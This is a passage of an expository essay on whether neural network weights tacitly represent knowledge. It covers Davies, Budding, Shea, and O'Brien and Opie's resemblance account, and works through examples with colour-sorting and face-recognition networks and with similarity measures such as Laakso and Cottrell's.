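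Davies looks at the causes of a speaker's understanding to decide which theory of a language the speaker tacitly knows. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 simple sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meaning of each word and a rule for combining them, so the derivations for the ten sentences about Anna all use the same premise about the name "Anna". Both theories predict the same understanding of all 100 sentences. A speaker has tacit knowledge of the second theory if a single inner state underlies the understanding of all ten sentences about Anna, in which case damage to that state should affect all ten.

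Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the idea with a network that names the city where a tourist attraction is. A version small enough to work by hand has three inputs, one for each of three ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. A positive output means Paris and a negative one means Berlin. There are at least two ways to build it with ReLU units:

- The shared network has one hidden unit with fan-in (1, 1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1.
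- The list network has three hidden units with fan-ins (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each with an outgoing weight of 1.

Both networks output 1 for each question, so we can't distinguish them by their answers. But changing the outgoing weight in the shared network from 1 to −1 changes all three answers to Berlin, while changing one outgoing weight in the list network changes only one answer. In a theory with the premise "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", all three answers follow from that premise. Only the shared network has a single cause of all three answers that corresponds to this premise.

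According to Budding, Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge: the system's inputs and outputs must represent something, inputs with related meanings must act through a common cause, and those inputs must share a property that leads them to that cause. Davies doubted that networks with distributed patterns of activation could meet the last condition, because the patterns vary with context. The pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all the coffee patterns share.

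Two patterns can differ in every entry and still have the same effect on a unit, which weakens this doubt. The patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ in both positions, but a unit with incoming weights (1, 1) gets a sum of 3 from each, so they share a property for that unit. Researchers would have to examine a trained network to find out whether it has a unit whose incoming weights work this way for coffee.

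### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge, and that there is early evidence that at least one does. She keeps the first two conditions and relaxes the third. Inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property, as long as their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses for words, are close together. The model should then process them similarly.

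Inputs that are close together can still affect a unit differently. A unit with incoming weights (100, −100) gets a sum of 0 from the input (1, 1) and a sum of 10 from (1.1, 1). The relaxed condition therefore makes a common cause more likely, but showing that there is one requires other evidence. The original condition may also be easier to meet than it seems. GPT-J, the model in Budding's main example, converts every occurrence of a token to the same initial list of numbers, so prompts that name the Eiffel Tower have an identical property at the input, although prompts that only describe it do not.

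Budding's evidence for the common cause comes from experiments that edited GPT-J's weights to change one fact. Answers to reworded questions mostly changed too, and unrelated answers mostly did not, which is how the shared network behaves. She calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not change the answers to reworded questions, or changed the answers to unrelated ones, and later work found that editing other layers could work about as well as editing the layers where the fact seemed to be stored. A model may also store the same fact in several layers.

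Another problem with evidence from edits is that an edit can create a common cause that was not there before. If we add a fourth hidden unit to the list network, with fan-in (1, 1, 1) and an outgoing weight of −2, the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1 for all three questions. The edit spreads to every question, although the original network handled each one separately. Removing or weakening an existing part is a better test, because if the model then fails on every wording of a question, those wordings already depended on that part.

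Even strong evidence of tacit knowledge would not show that weights have content, because Budding follows Davies in not requiring the common cause to stand for anything. She also sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word for a state that may involve no concepts or beliefs. Attributing tacit knowledge to a network means claiming that it has certain dispositions and that it produces the responses which belong together through the same cause.

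### Representations in the activations only

One can accept that networks represent things but deny that their weights do. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) argues that the representations are patterns of activation spread across each layer. Training gets different regions of input space to lead to different outputs, and the network transforms these patterns along the way. The network's memory of its training is implicit in its disposition to turn one pattern into the next. Training is meant to preserve all the existing responses when it adds a new one, but it adjusts the whole weight matrix to do so, which is why new learning so often damages old learning.

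Shea contrasts this with systems that also have an explicit memory. A program that learns video games can save each screen it sees, along with the reward that followed. When it sees a new screen, it averages the rewards saved with the most similar screens. Adding an entry doesn't change the old ones, so the system can learn from a single experience without forgetting earlier ones. But searching the memory takes longer as it grows. With an explicit memory, it makes sense to ask whether the system used a particular entry on a particular occasion, a question that Ramsey and colleagues thought had no meaning for their network.

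This account explains much without attributing content to the weights. But Shea adds that, to a first approximation, the right response in one region of input space can't be inferred from the right response in another. The network that judged sentences about animals is a small exception, since what it learned from other sentences carried over to "Cats have legs". Davies's common causes are one way to explain this carry-over, which a list of separate dispositions doesn't explain.

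O'Brien and Opie's objection to stopping at activations also applies to Shea's account. But to answer it, we need only describe how the weights implement the dispositions, which we can do without mentioning content.

### Knowledge without a feature

Some interpretability researchers have become interested in tacit representation because it bears on whether people can check that a model is safe. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind used the idea in 2024 to argue against the assumption that everything a model knows is a feature someone could find and label. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, and people could check whether it was safe by going through the list.

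Smith took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but something still has to choose a move from the picture. A second picture would raise the same problem, so at some point the player must simply respond appropriately. A network could therefore move knights correctly through many small mechanisms, with no feature for the rule about knights. Even where features exist, they can leave much unexplained. For example, we can know that a feature responds to Arabic text without knowing whether it depends on the alphabet alone or also on grammar.

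This argument shows that some of what a system can do must be tacit, but not how much. Smith's most striking example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which may choose a move because of a search through many positions. The reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. But AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs outside its network, and Smith did not expect to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights. He also accepted that models have many real features and that finding them is useful.

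Smith's notion is looser than Davies's. If a network moved knights correctly using a dozen unrelated mechanisms, one for each kind of position, it would still represent the rule tacitly in Smith's sense, but it would fail Davies's test because the correct moves would have no common cause.

### Evidence for each view

Nobody needs new experiments to show that trained weights carry information and store dispositions. The other views make predictions that could fail.

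If a network has tacit knowledge of a fact, weakening the right weights should damage every answer that depends on the fact, even when the questions are worded very differently, and leave other answers intact. Different methods of locating those weights should also agree. If the damage usually affected only one wording at a time, the network would be more like the list network. If every change that removed one fact also disturbed many unrelated ones, however carefully researchers chose it, that would support the view that stored items are inseparable.

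Smith's position would be stronger if researchers found an ability that a model kept after they removed every feature connected with it, but lost after they changed the weights. Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it. A set of features that predicted almost all of a model's behaviour, on new inputs and after interventions, would count against Smith.

Whether weights have content is harder to test, because Ramsey and his opponents can agree on every step of the arithmetic. Someone who knows that a street map shows a bridge in the wrong place can predict which journeys will go wrong without following the driver. Weights would have a similar claim to content if a mismatch between some part of them and the thing it supposedly stands for predicted which inputs the network would get wrong, more simply than running the network does. If destroying the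 match did not hurt the network's performance, the match would not be what made the network work, and Ramsey would have the better case.

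## Weights as filters that resemble the task

A street map represents a town because its lines are laid out like the town's streets. O'Brien and Opie propose that a trained network's weights represent things for a similar reason. They think training adjusts the weights in a fan-in so that, when drawn as a curve with one point for each weight, they have the shape of something in the task.

### Kinds of resemblance

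Two things have first-order resemblance if they share a physical property, as a paint sample and a wall do when they are the same colour. Brains can't represent most things this way, because brain tissue does not turn red or square when someone thinks about a red square.

Two things have second-order resemblance when the relations among the parts or states of one match the relations among those of the other, even if the parts or states themselves have nothing in common. For example, the length of the mercury column in a thermometer is nothing like a temperature, but the column is longer at higher temperatures, so the order of the lengths matches the order of the temperatures.

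O'Brien and Opie call second-order resemblance structural when the relations in the representing system are physical, such as distances on a paper map. For a map to resemble the ground in this way, its parts must pair with parts of the ground so that whenever one relation holds between two parts of the map, a corresponding relation holds between their partners on the ground. O'Brien and Opie allow a partial match, which preserves only some of the relations.

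In a colour network, each weight in a fan-in corresponds to the wavelength whose input it multiplies. The fan-in resembles a red spectrum to the extent that larger weights correspond to wavelengths at which red things reflect more light. A fan-in with 61 weights has 1,830 pairs of weights to compare. In a brain, the weights would be the strengths of connections between nerve cells, so their relative sizes would be physical facts, but in a simulation they are numbers in a computer's memory, and one is larger than another only in how the computer uses them in arithmetic.

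### Two experiments with colour

O'Brien and Opie took their task from Laakso and Cottrell, who in 2000 trained a network to sort 523 spectra into red, green, blue, yellow and purple. The spectra came from cards in the Munsell Book of Color, a standard set of colour samples. Each spectrum had one measurement every 5 nanometres from 400 to 700.

In their first experiment, O'Brien and Opie compared 20 trained networks and found that the correlations for the 190 pairs formed a bell curve centred on zero. They concluded that the networks had no simple first-order relation to one another, and therefore probably none to the task. Any resemblance would have to be in some higher-order structure of the weights, so they next examined the fan-ins.

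The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method compares hidden unit 1 in one network with hidden unit 1 in another, and the numbering is arbitrary. If every network had learned the same three fan-ins in a random order, there would be six possible orders, so only about one pair in six, or 32 of the 190, would have matching orders and a correlation near 1. The bell curve has no separate cluster near 1, which rules out this simple case but not less obvious similarities.

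In the second experiment, O'Brien and Opie reduced the task to about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue, and trained a series of networks on it, again with three hidden units. They drew each fan-in as a curve and compared it with the mean spectrum of each colour. In the one network they show, which they call typical, the fan-in of hidden unit 1 looks like the mean blue spectrum, that of unit 2 like the red, and that of unit 3 like the green.

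They judged this match only by eye and did not report how many of the networks had it. Townsend later tested the proposal on other networks. The smaller task also made a match more likely. It has as many hidden units as colours, so each colour can have its own fan-in, which is impossible with five colours and three hidden units. It also leaves out yellow things, which reflect much of the same light as red and green ones, and purple things, which reflect much of the same light as red and blue ones.

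### A filter with four wavelength bins

O'Brien and Opie describe each fan-in as a filter that looks for input of a particular shape. Four wavelength bins, running from short wavelengths to long ones, are enough to show how this works. Suppose a hidden unit has the fan-in (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0) and no bias. A red card reflects 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 of the light in the four bins, so each weight is 0.1 more than the matching value for the red card. The unit's sum for this card is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.42 + 0.90 = 1.40. Other cards give these sums:

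| Card | Light reflected in each bin | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) | 1.40 |
| Blue | (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.58 |
| Light grey | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.98 |
| Dark red | (0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.45) | 0.70 |
| Medium grey | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.88 |

The filter separates the red card from the blue one, but the light grey card gives the largest sum, and the medium grey card gives a larger sum than the dark red one. A brighter card has larger input values, so it can give a larger sum even when its pattern matches the weights less well. Dividing each sum by the lengths of the input and weight vectors would correct for brightness and give about 0.996 for the red card, 0.86 for light grey and 0.44 for blue, but a standard unit doesn't do this division.

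Even if the fan-in were an exact copy of the red card's spectrum, the sum would be higher for the light grey card (1.62) than for the red one (1.22). Lowering every weight by the same amount, to give (−0.35, −0.25, 0.15, 0.45), fixes the problem. The differences between the weights stay the same, and so does the shape, but the sums are now 0.41 for red, about −0.36 for blue and 0 for any grey card. Two fan-ins can therefore have the same shape as the red spectrum and still give very different sums for grey.

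The network can also solve the problem in its next layer. Suppose another hidden unit has a blue-shaped fan-in, (0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2), and an output unit subtracts this unit's activation from the red-shaped unit's. If both hidden units use ReLU, the output unit's sum is 0.81 for the red card, −0.64 for the blue card and only 0.09 for the light grey card. The hidden fan-ins still resemble colours, but sorting the cards now also depends on the output weights.

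### How the filters are meant to answer Ramsey

Ramsey asked what we gain by calling the weights representations. O'Brien and Opie answer that a fan-in's resemblance to the typical red spectrum makes it represent that spectrum and also makes the hidden unit respond strongly to red cards. O'Brien and Opie conclude that what the weights represent helps explain the network's success, because the network sorts the cards correctly as a result of its weights matching the task.

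Ramsey had also objected that no single weight governs a particular step of the computation. But O'Brien and Opie's representations are whole fan-ins, each of which sets the activity of its own hidden unit. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, a thesis that O'Brien and Opie supervised, adds that it may be wrong to compare weights with rules. A map is not a list of instructions, so nobody expects each part of it to control a separate step. On this view, the weights represent the things the task is about rather than the steps for dealing with them.

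In an example Simms takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, a network that recognises a friend's face might represent what different views of the face have in common, even though no single view shows it. Similarly, a fan-in with the shape of the mean red spectrum could help with every red card, even if no card had exactly that spectrum.

Weights have an advantage over activations here because all the weights in a fan-in exist at once and act together on every input. O'Brien and Opie think that hidden activation patterns also resemble the task, but a hidden layer has only one pattern at a time, so it is hard to see how the relations among its patterns could affect what happens to a particular card. Simms thinks this advantage makes weights a promising place to look for resemblance, but doubts that resemblance can explain all mental representation. For example, it seems poorly suited to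 keeping track of one object as it changes.

The four-bin filter shows how a fan-in could misrepresent something. Suppose damage lowers its last weight from 1.0 to 0.2. The sums become 0.68 for the red card and 0.50 for the blue one, so the gap shrinks from 0.82 to 0.18. Anyone who compared the damaged fan-in with the red spectrum would see that the last weight was too low, and could predict that the unit would respond too weakly to cards that reflect mostly long wavelengths.

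But a fan-in can match the red spectrum poorly and still tell the cards apart. The fan-in (0, 0, 0, 1) ignores the first three bins, so it has little of the red spectrum's shape. It gives 0.9 for the red card and 0.1 for the blue one, a gap of 0.80, almost as large as the original filter's. The last bin is enough to tell red from blue on this task, and the red-shaped fan-in is only one of many that work.

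### How training puts inputs into the weights

Gradient descent gives a reason to expect some resemblance between fan-ins and inputs. Let s be the spectrum on one card, written as a list of numbers, and let z = w · s + b be the hidden unit's sum. Raising one weight slightly changes z in proportion to the matching entry of s. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to z, the slopes for all the weights in the fan-in are therefore the entries of δs. With a step size η, training changes the fan-in like this:

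new w = old w − ηδs

Each step adds a multiple of the current spectrum. The multiple is positive if a larger sum would lower the loss and negative if a smaller one would. After T steps, the fan-in is

w = w₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_T s_T

where w₀ is the random starting fan-in, s₁ is the spectrum at the first step, and c₁ is its multiple. A trained fan-in is therefore its starting value plus a signed mixture of training inputs.

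For example, a unit's weights might start at (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0). A red card with a multiple of 0.5 adds (0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.45), which gives (0.15, 0.1, 0.4, 0.45). The blue card, with a multiple of −0.5, then subtracts (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05), which leaves (−0.25, −0.2, 0.3, 0.4). After these two steps, the weights rise from left to right, as the red spectrum does.

The sign of each multiple depends on the unit's outgoing weights. If the unit's activity raises the output for "red", training on red cards tends to add red spectra to its incoming weights. If the activity lowers that output, training tends to subtract them, which can produce an upside-down red spectrum.

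If training added the same total multiple of every red card's spectrum and none of the other cards' spectra, a fan-in would take the shape of the mean red spectrum, because equal amounts of the 25 red spectra add up to a multiple of their mean. In practice, cards that the network still gets wrong usually get larger multiples than cards it has already learned, and training also subtracts the spectra of other colours. The starting values also affect the fan-in's shape, unless the changes from training are much larger.

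A filter for red can still resemble the red spectrum after another colour's spectrum is subtracted. The red spectrum minus the blue one is (−0.7, −0.4, 0.4, 0.8). These weights rise from left to right, as the red spectrum does, because the blue spectrum falls where the red one rises.

A yellow card gives a different result. Suppose it reflects (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9). Subtracting this from the red spectrum gives (0, −0.3, −0.3, 0), which dips in the middle and matches the red spectrum in only two of the six comparisons. A unit with this fan-in and a bias of 0.33 still separates the two cards, with sums of 0.09 for red and −0.09 for yellow. A network that has to tell similar things apart may have fan-ins that look like the differences between them. This problem may not have come up with O'Brien and Opie's three colours because they differ so much.

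The derivation also suggests that judging a match by eye can mislead. Reflectance spectra are smooth, so any mixture of them is too. If training adds enough to the weights to hide their jagged starting values, a fan-in will look something like a spectrum whatever the mixture is. Its smoothness shows that training has shaped it, but not that it represents red.

The exact rule holds for ordinary gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant, scales each weight's step separately, so the total change may not be a mixture of the inputs.

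### Objections to resemblance

A fan-in could resemble its training inputs without representing anything, just as a footprint resembles the sole of the shoe that made it. Philosophers have long argued that resemblance is not enough for representation. In 1969, Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance works in both directions, but representation usually doesn't. A portrait can represent the Duke of Wellington, but he doesn't represent the portrait. Two cars from the same assembly line also resemble each other, but neither represents the other.

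Defenders of resemblance reply that for one thing to represent another, something must also use the first to deal with the second. A trained colour network meets this requirement because it uses its fan-ins to sort spectra, and not the reverse. The footprint doesn't meet it unless someone, such as a detective, uses it.

Second-order resemblance is also very easy to find. Given any two collections of the same size, we can pair their members so that some relation in one matches a chosen relation in the other. In 2018 Shea gave the example of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which match the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under some pairing. The four weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 are exactly proportional to the ages of sisters who are 2, 3, 7 and 10, but nobody would say that the fan-in represents the sisters.

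Most of this objection fails because the network's wiring determines which weight goes with which wavelength. Reversing the fan-in to (1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2) lowers the sum for the red card from 1.40 to 0.60 and raises the sum for the blue card from 0.58 to 1.30. The pairing is therefore a fact about how the network works and doesn't depend on the observer.

But the same fan-in could stand for the average red card, the difference between red and blue, or any steady rise from short wavelengths to long ones, since all of these put the four bins in the same order. The uncertainty is greater when a fan-in is used for more than one colour, as at least some must be in the five-colour networks. Each weight is then part of several partial matches, and the theory does not specify which of them gives the weight its content.

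Because resemblances are easy to find, Shea counted a match only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must respond systematically to the relation among its parts, and the matching relation in the world must matter for the system's task. The match must also help explain how the system succeeds at the task.

One of Shea's examples is a group of cells in a rat's brain that each respond to one place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Before it moves, a rat seems to run through sequences of these cells and choose a short route, so it relies on the match between how the cells are linked and how the places are arranged. Honeybee dances stand for directions, and the relations among the dances also match the relations among the directions. But a bee that watches a dance doesn't compare it with other dances, so it doesn't use those relations.

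Fan-ins seem to meet Shea's first condition. In the four-bin filter, moving 0.1 of the reflected light from the first bin to the last raises the sum by 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.08. The same calculation works for any two bins, so the unit responds systematically to differences between its weights. The colours also matter for the task.

Even so, Shea would probably not call a fan-in a structural representation. He distinguishes the states a system calculates with from the steps that transform them. A step may work only because something is true of the world, and Shea allows us to say the system represents that fact implicitly, but he thinks no part of the system stands for it in a way that other steps could use. The rat can activate its place cells in sequence while it is standing still, whereas a fan-in is used only when a spectrum arrives.

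Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that structural similarity can cause a system's success, and that we can test this by increasing or decreasing the similarity and checking whether performance changes. For the colour networks, a fair test would compare changes that weaken a fan-in's match to the mean spectrum with equally large changes that preserve the match. Damaging a fan-in without this comparison would prove little, because most large changes to a trained network's weights make it perform worse.

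Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that even if the match did matter, it would not be enough to make something a representation. The position of a gun's firing pin shows whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin for that reason. Yet the pin only passes on the effect of the trigger, and saying that it represents the trigger adds nothing. Facchin argues that some devices of this kind meet even Gładziejewski's definition of structural representation, which is the most demanding one.

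That definition requires more than a useful match. The representation must be able to guide action when the thing it represents is absent, and the system must be able to detect when the representation is wrong. The fan-ins in O'Brien and Opie's networks have trouble meeting either requirement. They do nothing until an input arrives, and after training the network cannot detect that a fan-in has the wrong shape.

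A lock is perhaps a closer comparison than a firing pin. The lengths of its pins match the cuts in the right key, which explains why that key opens the lock and others don't. We could even predict from a badly made pin which keys would fail. The match is used in one direction, and each pin's position fixes which cut it goes with, just as the wiring does for weights. But we can explain how a lock works without saying that it represents its key. O'Brien and Opie's reply to Ramsey therefore needs some difference between a fan-in and a lock other than the causal role of the match, since the match has a causal role in both.

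## What happened when the resemblance account was tried on more networks

O'Brien and Opie showed the fan-ins of only one network, which had three hidden units and sorted three colours. Townsend, whose thesis they supervised, went back to all five colours and varied the number of hidden units. Some fan-ins looked like the mean spectrum of a colour, but many did not. Yet the hidden activations of networks trained on this task agreed closely.

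### Fan-ins in narrower and wider networks

Townsend plotted fan-ins from six networks as curves beside the mean spectra of red, yellow, green, blue and purple. All six networks took the same 61-value spectra as input. Two had five hidden units, and the others had two, three, four and 25. The thesis shows only five of the 25 fan-ins from the widest network, so the comparison covers 24 curves.

The resemblance account should work best for networks with five hidden units, because each colour can have its own fan-in. In the two networks of this size, some of the ten fan-ins had roughly the shape of a mean spectrum, but others did not. Townsend found no clear match in the networks with two, three, four or 25 hidden units. Some of the curves were so erratic that they were hard to connect with anything in the task.

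The erratic shapes are probably left over from the random starting values, because training adds only mixtures of smooth spectra to a fan-in. This is also true of Townsend's training method, a variant of gradient descent that uses the same multipliers for every weight. The jagged parts may also matter less than they seem to. If two neighbouring wavelengths have input values of 0.60 and 0.61, raising the weight on one by 0.1 and lowering the weight on the other by 0.1 changes the unit's sum by only 0.001. Someone comparing curves by eye could therefore reject a fan-in because of bumps that hardly affect what the unit does.

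Townsend suggests that the shapes of the mean spectra may be spread across the fan-ins in complicated combinations. But combinations can match almost anything. Parkkinen and colleagues measured 1,257 Munsell cards at the same 61 wavelengths and found that they could represent all the spectra well by mixing as many as eight characteristic curves. If the fan-ins of a 25-unit layer contain enough different mixtures of those curves, some weighted sum of them will come close to the mean red spectrum, but others will come close to the spectrum of any single card and to many curves that match no card. A claim that the whole layer resembles the task therefore needs some limit on which combinations count.

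### What a numerical test would need

Townsend judged the matches by eye on a handful of networks and concludes only that the account is hard to extend to networks in general. A numerical test would be more convincing evidence for or against the account. The thesis describes 120 networks trained on the five colours, with 1,620 hidden fan-ins in total.

The test would need a similarity score, such as the correlation between a fan-in's 61 weights and the 61 values of a mean spectrum. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by the curves' overall height and scale. An upside-down copy of the red spectrum would score −1.

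A high score would mean little without knowing what score to expect by chance. In the example with four wavelength bins, the fan-in (0, 0, 0, 1) gives no weight to three of the bins, yet its correlation with the red card's spectrum is 0.81. Short lists often match by accident. Two random lists of 61 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, while two random lists of eight numbers typically have one of about 0.38. A smooth curve made from eight characteristic shapes behaves more like the list of eight, and choosing the best match among five colours raises the chance score further.

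A suitable baseline would be networks trained on the same spectra with the colour labels shuffled among the cards. Their fan-ins would also be mixtures of spectra, but unrelated to colour. If fan-ins from the properly trained networks matched the mean spectra no better than those from the shuffled networks, the resemblance would come from the smoothness of the data.

### Comparing activations by their distances

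Nobody can compare the weights of a three-unit network and a 25-unit network entry by entry, because the matrices have different sizes. In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a similar problem for activations, asking how anyone could tell that two activation spaces with different axes represent the same things.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the axes need not match as long as the points are the same distances apart. They published a longer account of their method in 2000. It starts by giving both networks the same m inputs and recording the point that each input produces in each hidden layer. The next step is to measure the distance between every pair of points within each network, which gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 numbers. For 627 colour cards, each list has 196,251 entries. The similarity of the networks is the correlation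 between the lists:

r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²)

Here dᵢ and eᵢ are the distances for the same pair of inputs in the two networks, and d̄ and ē are the average distances.

Suppose a network with two hidden units places three inputs at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. A network with three hidden units places the same inputs at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9), with distances of 6, 8 and 10. The correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1, although the networks have different numbers of units and no activation pattern in common. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points together leaves the distances unchanged, and doubling every distance doesn't affect the correlation.

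Laakso and Cottrell tried the resemblance account on colour networks with between three and ten hidden units and found an average correlation of 0.93. Distances in the hidden layers correlated at only about 0.23 with distances between the input spectra, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

Laakso and Cottrell also trained networks on an arbitrary code that gave each card's serial number as three digits. The cards were in colour order, so the numbers still carried some information about colour. These networks agreed with one another just as well, but their correlation with the networks that received spectra in the same experiment was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely reason was shorter training, since an earlier experiment with longer training had given higher agreement.

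### Agreement among the colour networks

Townsend's 120 colour networks had from two to 25 hidden units, with five networks of each size, and correctly sorted 99.9% of the cards on average. Townsend applied Laakso and Cottrell's method to all 7,140 pairs of networks, using three sets of distances. The correlations averaged 0.90 for distances among all the cards, 0.92 for distances among the category prototypes (the average activation points for each colour), and 0.66 for distances among cards of the same colour.

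The score for all the cards is weaker evidence than it looks. Any accurate network must place cards of the same colour close together and cards of different colours further apart. About one pair of cards in five has the same colour, so the short distances fall in the same places in every network's list. If the distances within a colour were all zero, and those between colours varied independently in each network with a standard deviation of 15% of their average, the correlation between two networks' lists would still be about 0.90.

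Clustering can also explain why networks trained on different tasks correlated weakly. Townsend trained another 120 networks to sort the same cards by lightness, and their correlation with the hue networks was only 0.17. This shows that the hidden layers depend on the task, but any networks that group the cards differently would correlate weakly.

The prototypes are more informative, because each colour contributes a single point. Five prototypes have only ten distances between them, so each comparison uses little data, but the agreement held across thousands of pairs. Townsend also compared the prototypes with five points spaced evenly around a circle, which is how the Munsell system arranges the hues, and found a correlation of 0.89. Five such points have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for the rest, so the correlation means that the networks tended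 to place neighbouring hues closer together, even though their training had rewarded them only for telling the hues apart.

Some of this order was already in the input spectra. The distances between the hidden prototypes had an average correlation of 0.76 with the distances between the mean spectra. But the networks' arrangements were more similar to one another than to the arrangement of the spectra, so training seems to have changed it in a similar way each time.

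Prototypes also make it possible to compare networks that received different inputs. Townsend trained 105 networks on a larger set of cards, with 421 values per spectrum and ten hues instead of five. On the five hues that both groups had learned, the new networks' prototypes correlated at 0.90 with those of the original networks.

### Face networks with no shared arrangement

The agreement did not always carry over to faces. Townsend used two sets of photographs, the CAFE set, with eight pictures of each of ten people, and the Yale set, with 11 pictures of each of 15 people. The networks had to name the person in each picture. For each set, Townsend trained 105 small networks with between five and 25 hidden units, which makes 5,460 pairs, and 20 larger ones with 80 hidden units, which makes 190 pairs. The average correlations by Laakso and Cottrell's method were:

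| Photographs | Hidden units | All pictures | Prototypes | Within one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | 5 to 25 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| CAFE | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Yale | 5 to 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Yale | 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The small networks named almost every picture correctly, and their scores for all the pictures were high. But they showed almost no agreement about which people were closer together. Townsend suggests they may have been too small to encode relations between people that the task did not require.

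The larger networks did agree, but training may not be the reason. A wide layer with random weights tends to preserve the distances between its inputs, so two untrained networks of this size might agree as well. Scores for untrained networks would show whether training is responsible, but Townsend does not report them.

### Why two measures give opposite verdicts

The philosopher Paul Churchland, who used Laakso and Cottrell's results to answer Fodor and Lepore, also proposed a measure of his own in 1998. He pictured the prototypes as the corners of a solid shape and compared the lengths of the matching edges:

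similarity = 1 − average of |dᵢ − ceᵢ| / (dᵢ + ceᵢ)

The number c rescales the lengths in one network so that they have the same total as those in the other. When Townsend applied this formula to the small face networks, the prototypes scored 0.94 for the CAFE pictures and 0.93 for the Yale pictures. Laakso and Cottrell's method had given 0.07 for both.

A network with three prototypes shows how this can happen. Suppose the distances between them are 9, 10 and 11, and compare this network with three others:

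| Distances in the other network | Laakso and Cottrell | Churchland |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 14 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 11, 8, 11 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 11, 10, 9 | −1 | 0.93 |

Laakso and Cottrell's formula subtracts the average distance from every entry, so the score depends on which distances are longer than average and which are shorter. Churchland's formula does not subtract the average. If all the distances are near 10 in both networks, the difference between any two corresponding distances is small compared with their sum, so the score is high whichever distances are longer. In the table, the network that reverses the order of the distances scores higher by Churchland's formula than the one that exaggerates the differences between them.

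Churchland's measure therefore needs a chance baseline too. Townsend's plots of small colour networks showed that activations tended to gather at the corners and edges of activation space. Suppose face networks with 15 hidden units did the same, and each network assigned every person a corner at random. Two people would differ on seven or eight units on average, and the distances between people would vary by about 13%. Two such networks would have unrelated arrangements of people, but they would score about 0.93 by Churchland's formula and about zero by Laakso and Cottrell's.

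With the same chance arrangement, and every picture on its own person's corner, the correlation across all the pictures in the CAFE set would be about 0.84, close to the 0.83 that Townsend found. So the small face networks scored roughly as expected if they all grouped the pictures by person but shared no arrangement of the people.

Townsend prefers Laakso and Cottrell's method because it responds to the arrangement of the points. It is the right method for testing structural resemblance, which is about relations between things. Churchland's score still describes sizes correctly, since the distances between people were probably much the same in every network. For the colour networks the choice hardly matters, because the prototypes score above 0.9 on both measures.

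### What similar activations leave open

Townsend takes the colour results as support for the part of O'Brien and Opie's theory that concerns activations, because the arrangement of the hidden points matched the arrangement of the hues across networks with very different weights. Fodor and Lepore (1999) were not persuaded that such a match shows shared content. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, they pointed out that the axes of an activation space are neurons or units, while the axes of a space of meanings would be properties such as redness. Even if states could be matched across two brains, someone would still have to argue that the matching states mean the same thing.

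Inferring a network's mechanism from its activations is also risky. Neuroscientists compare brains with one another and with artificial networks using representational similarity analysis, a method closely related to Laakso and Cottrell's. Its results conflict, especially in comparisons between primate visual systems and deep networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that incorrect inferences about mechanism could have produced these conflicts.

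Two small colour networks show how the same arrangement can come from different weights. Network A has two hidden units, whose fan-ins are exact copies of the red card's spectrum, (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), and the blue card's, (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1). In network B, one fan-in is the sum of those two spectra and the other is the red spectrum minus the blue one:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in of unit 1 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0) |
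| Fan-in of unit 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.7, −0.4, 0.4, 0.8) |
| Sums for the red card | (1.22, 0.41) | (1.63, 0.81) |
| Sums for the blue card | (0.41, 1.05) | (1.46, −0.64) |
| Distance between the cards | 1.03 | 1.46 |

Before any activation function, the distance between any two cards in network B is about 1.41 times the distance in network A. Both sets of weights therefore spread the cards out in the same way, and Laakso and Cottrell's method gives a perfect score of 1, as would later measures such as centred kernel alignment. But the fan-ins show a difference that these measures don't detect. Network A compares each card with two colours, whereas neither fan-in in network B has the shape of the blue spectrum. Unit 1 in network B responds mainly to how bright a card is, and unit 2 to whether it reflects more long wavelengths than short ones.

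## Why very different weights can do the same job

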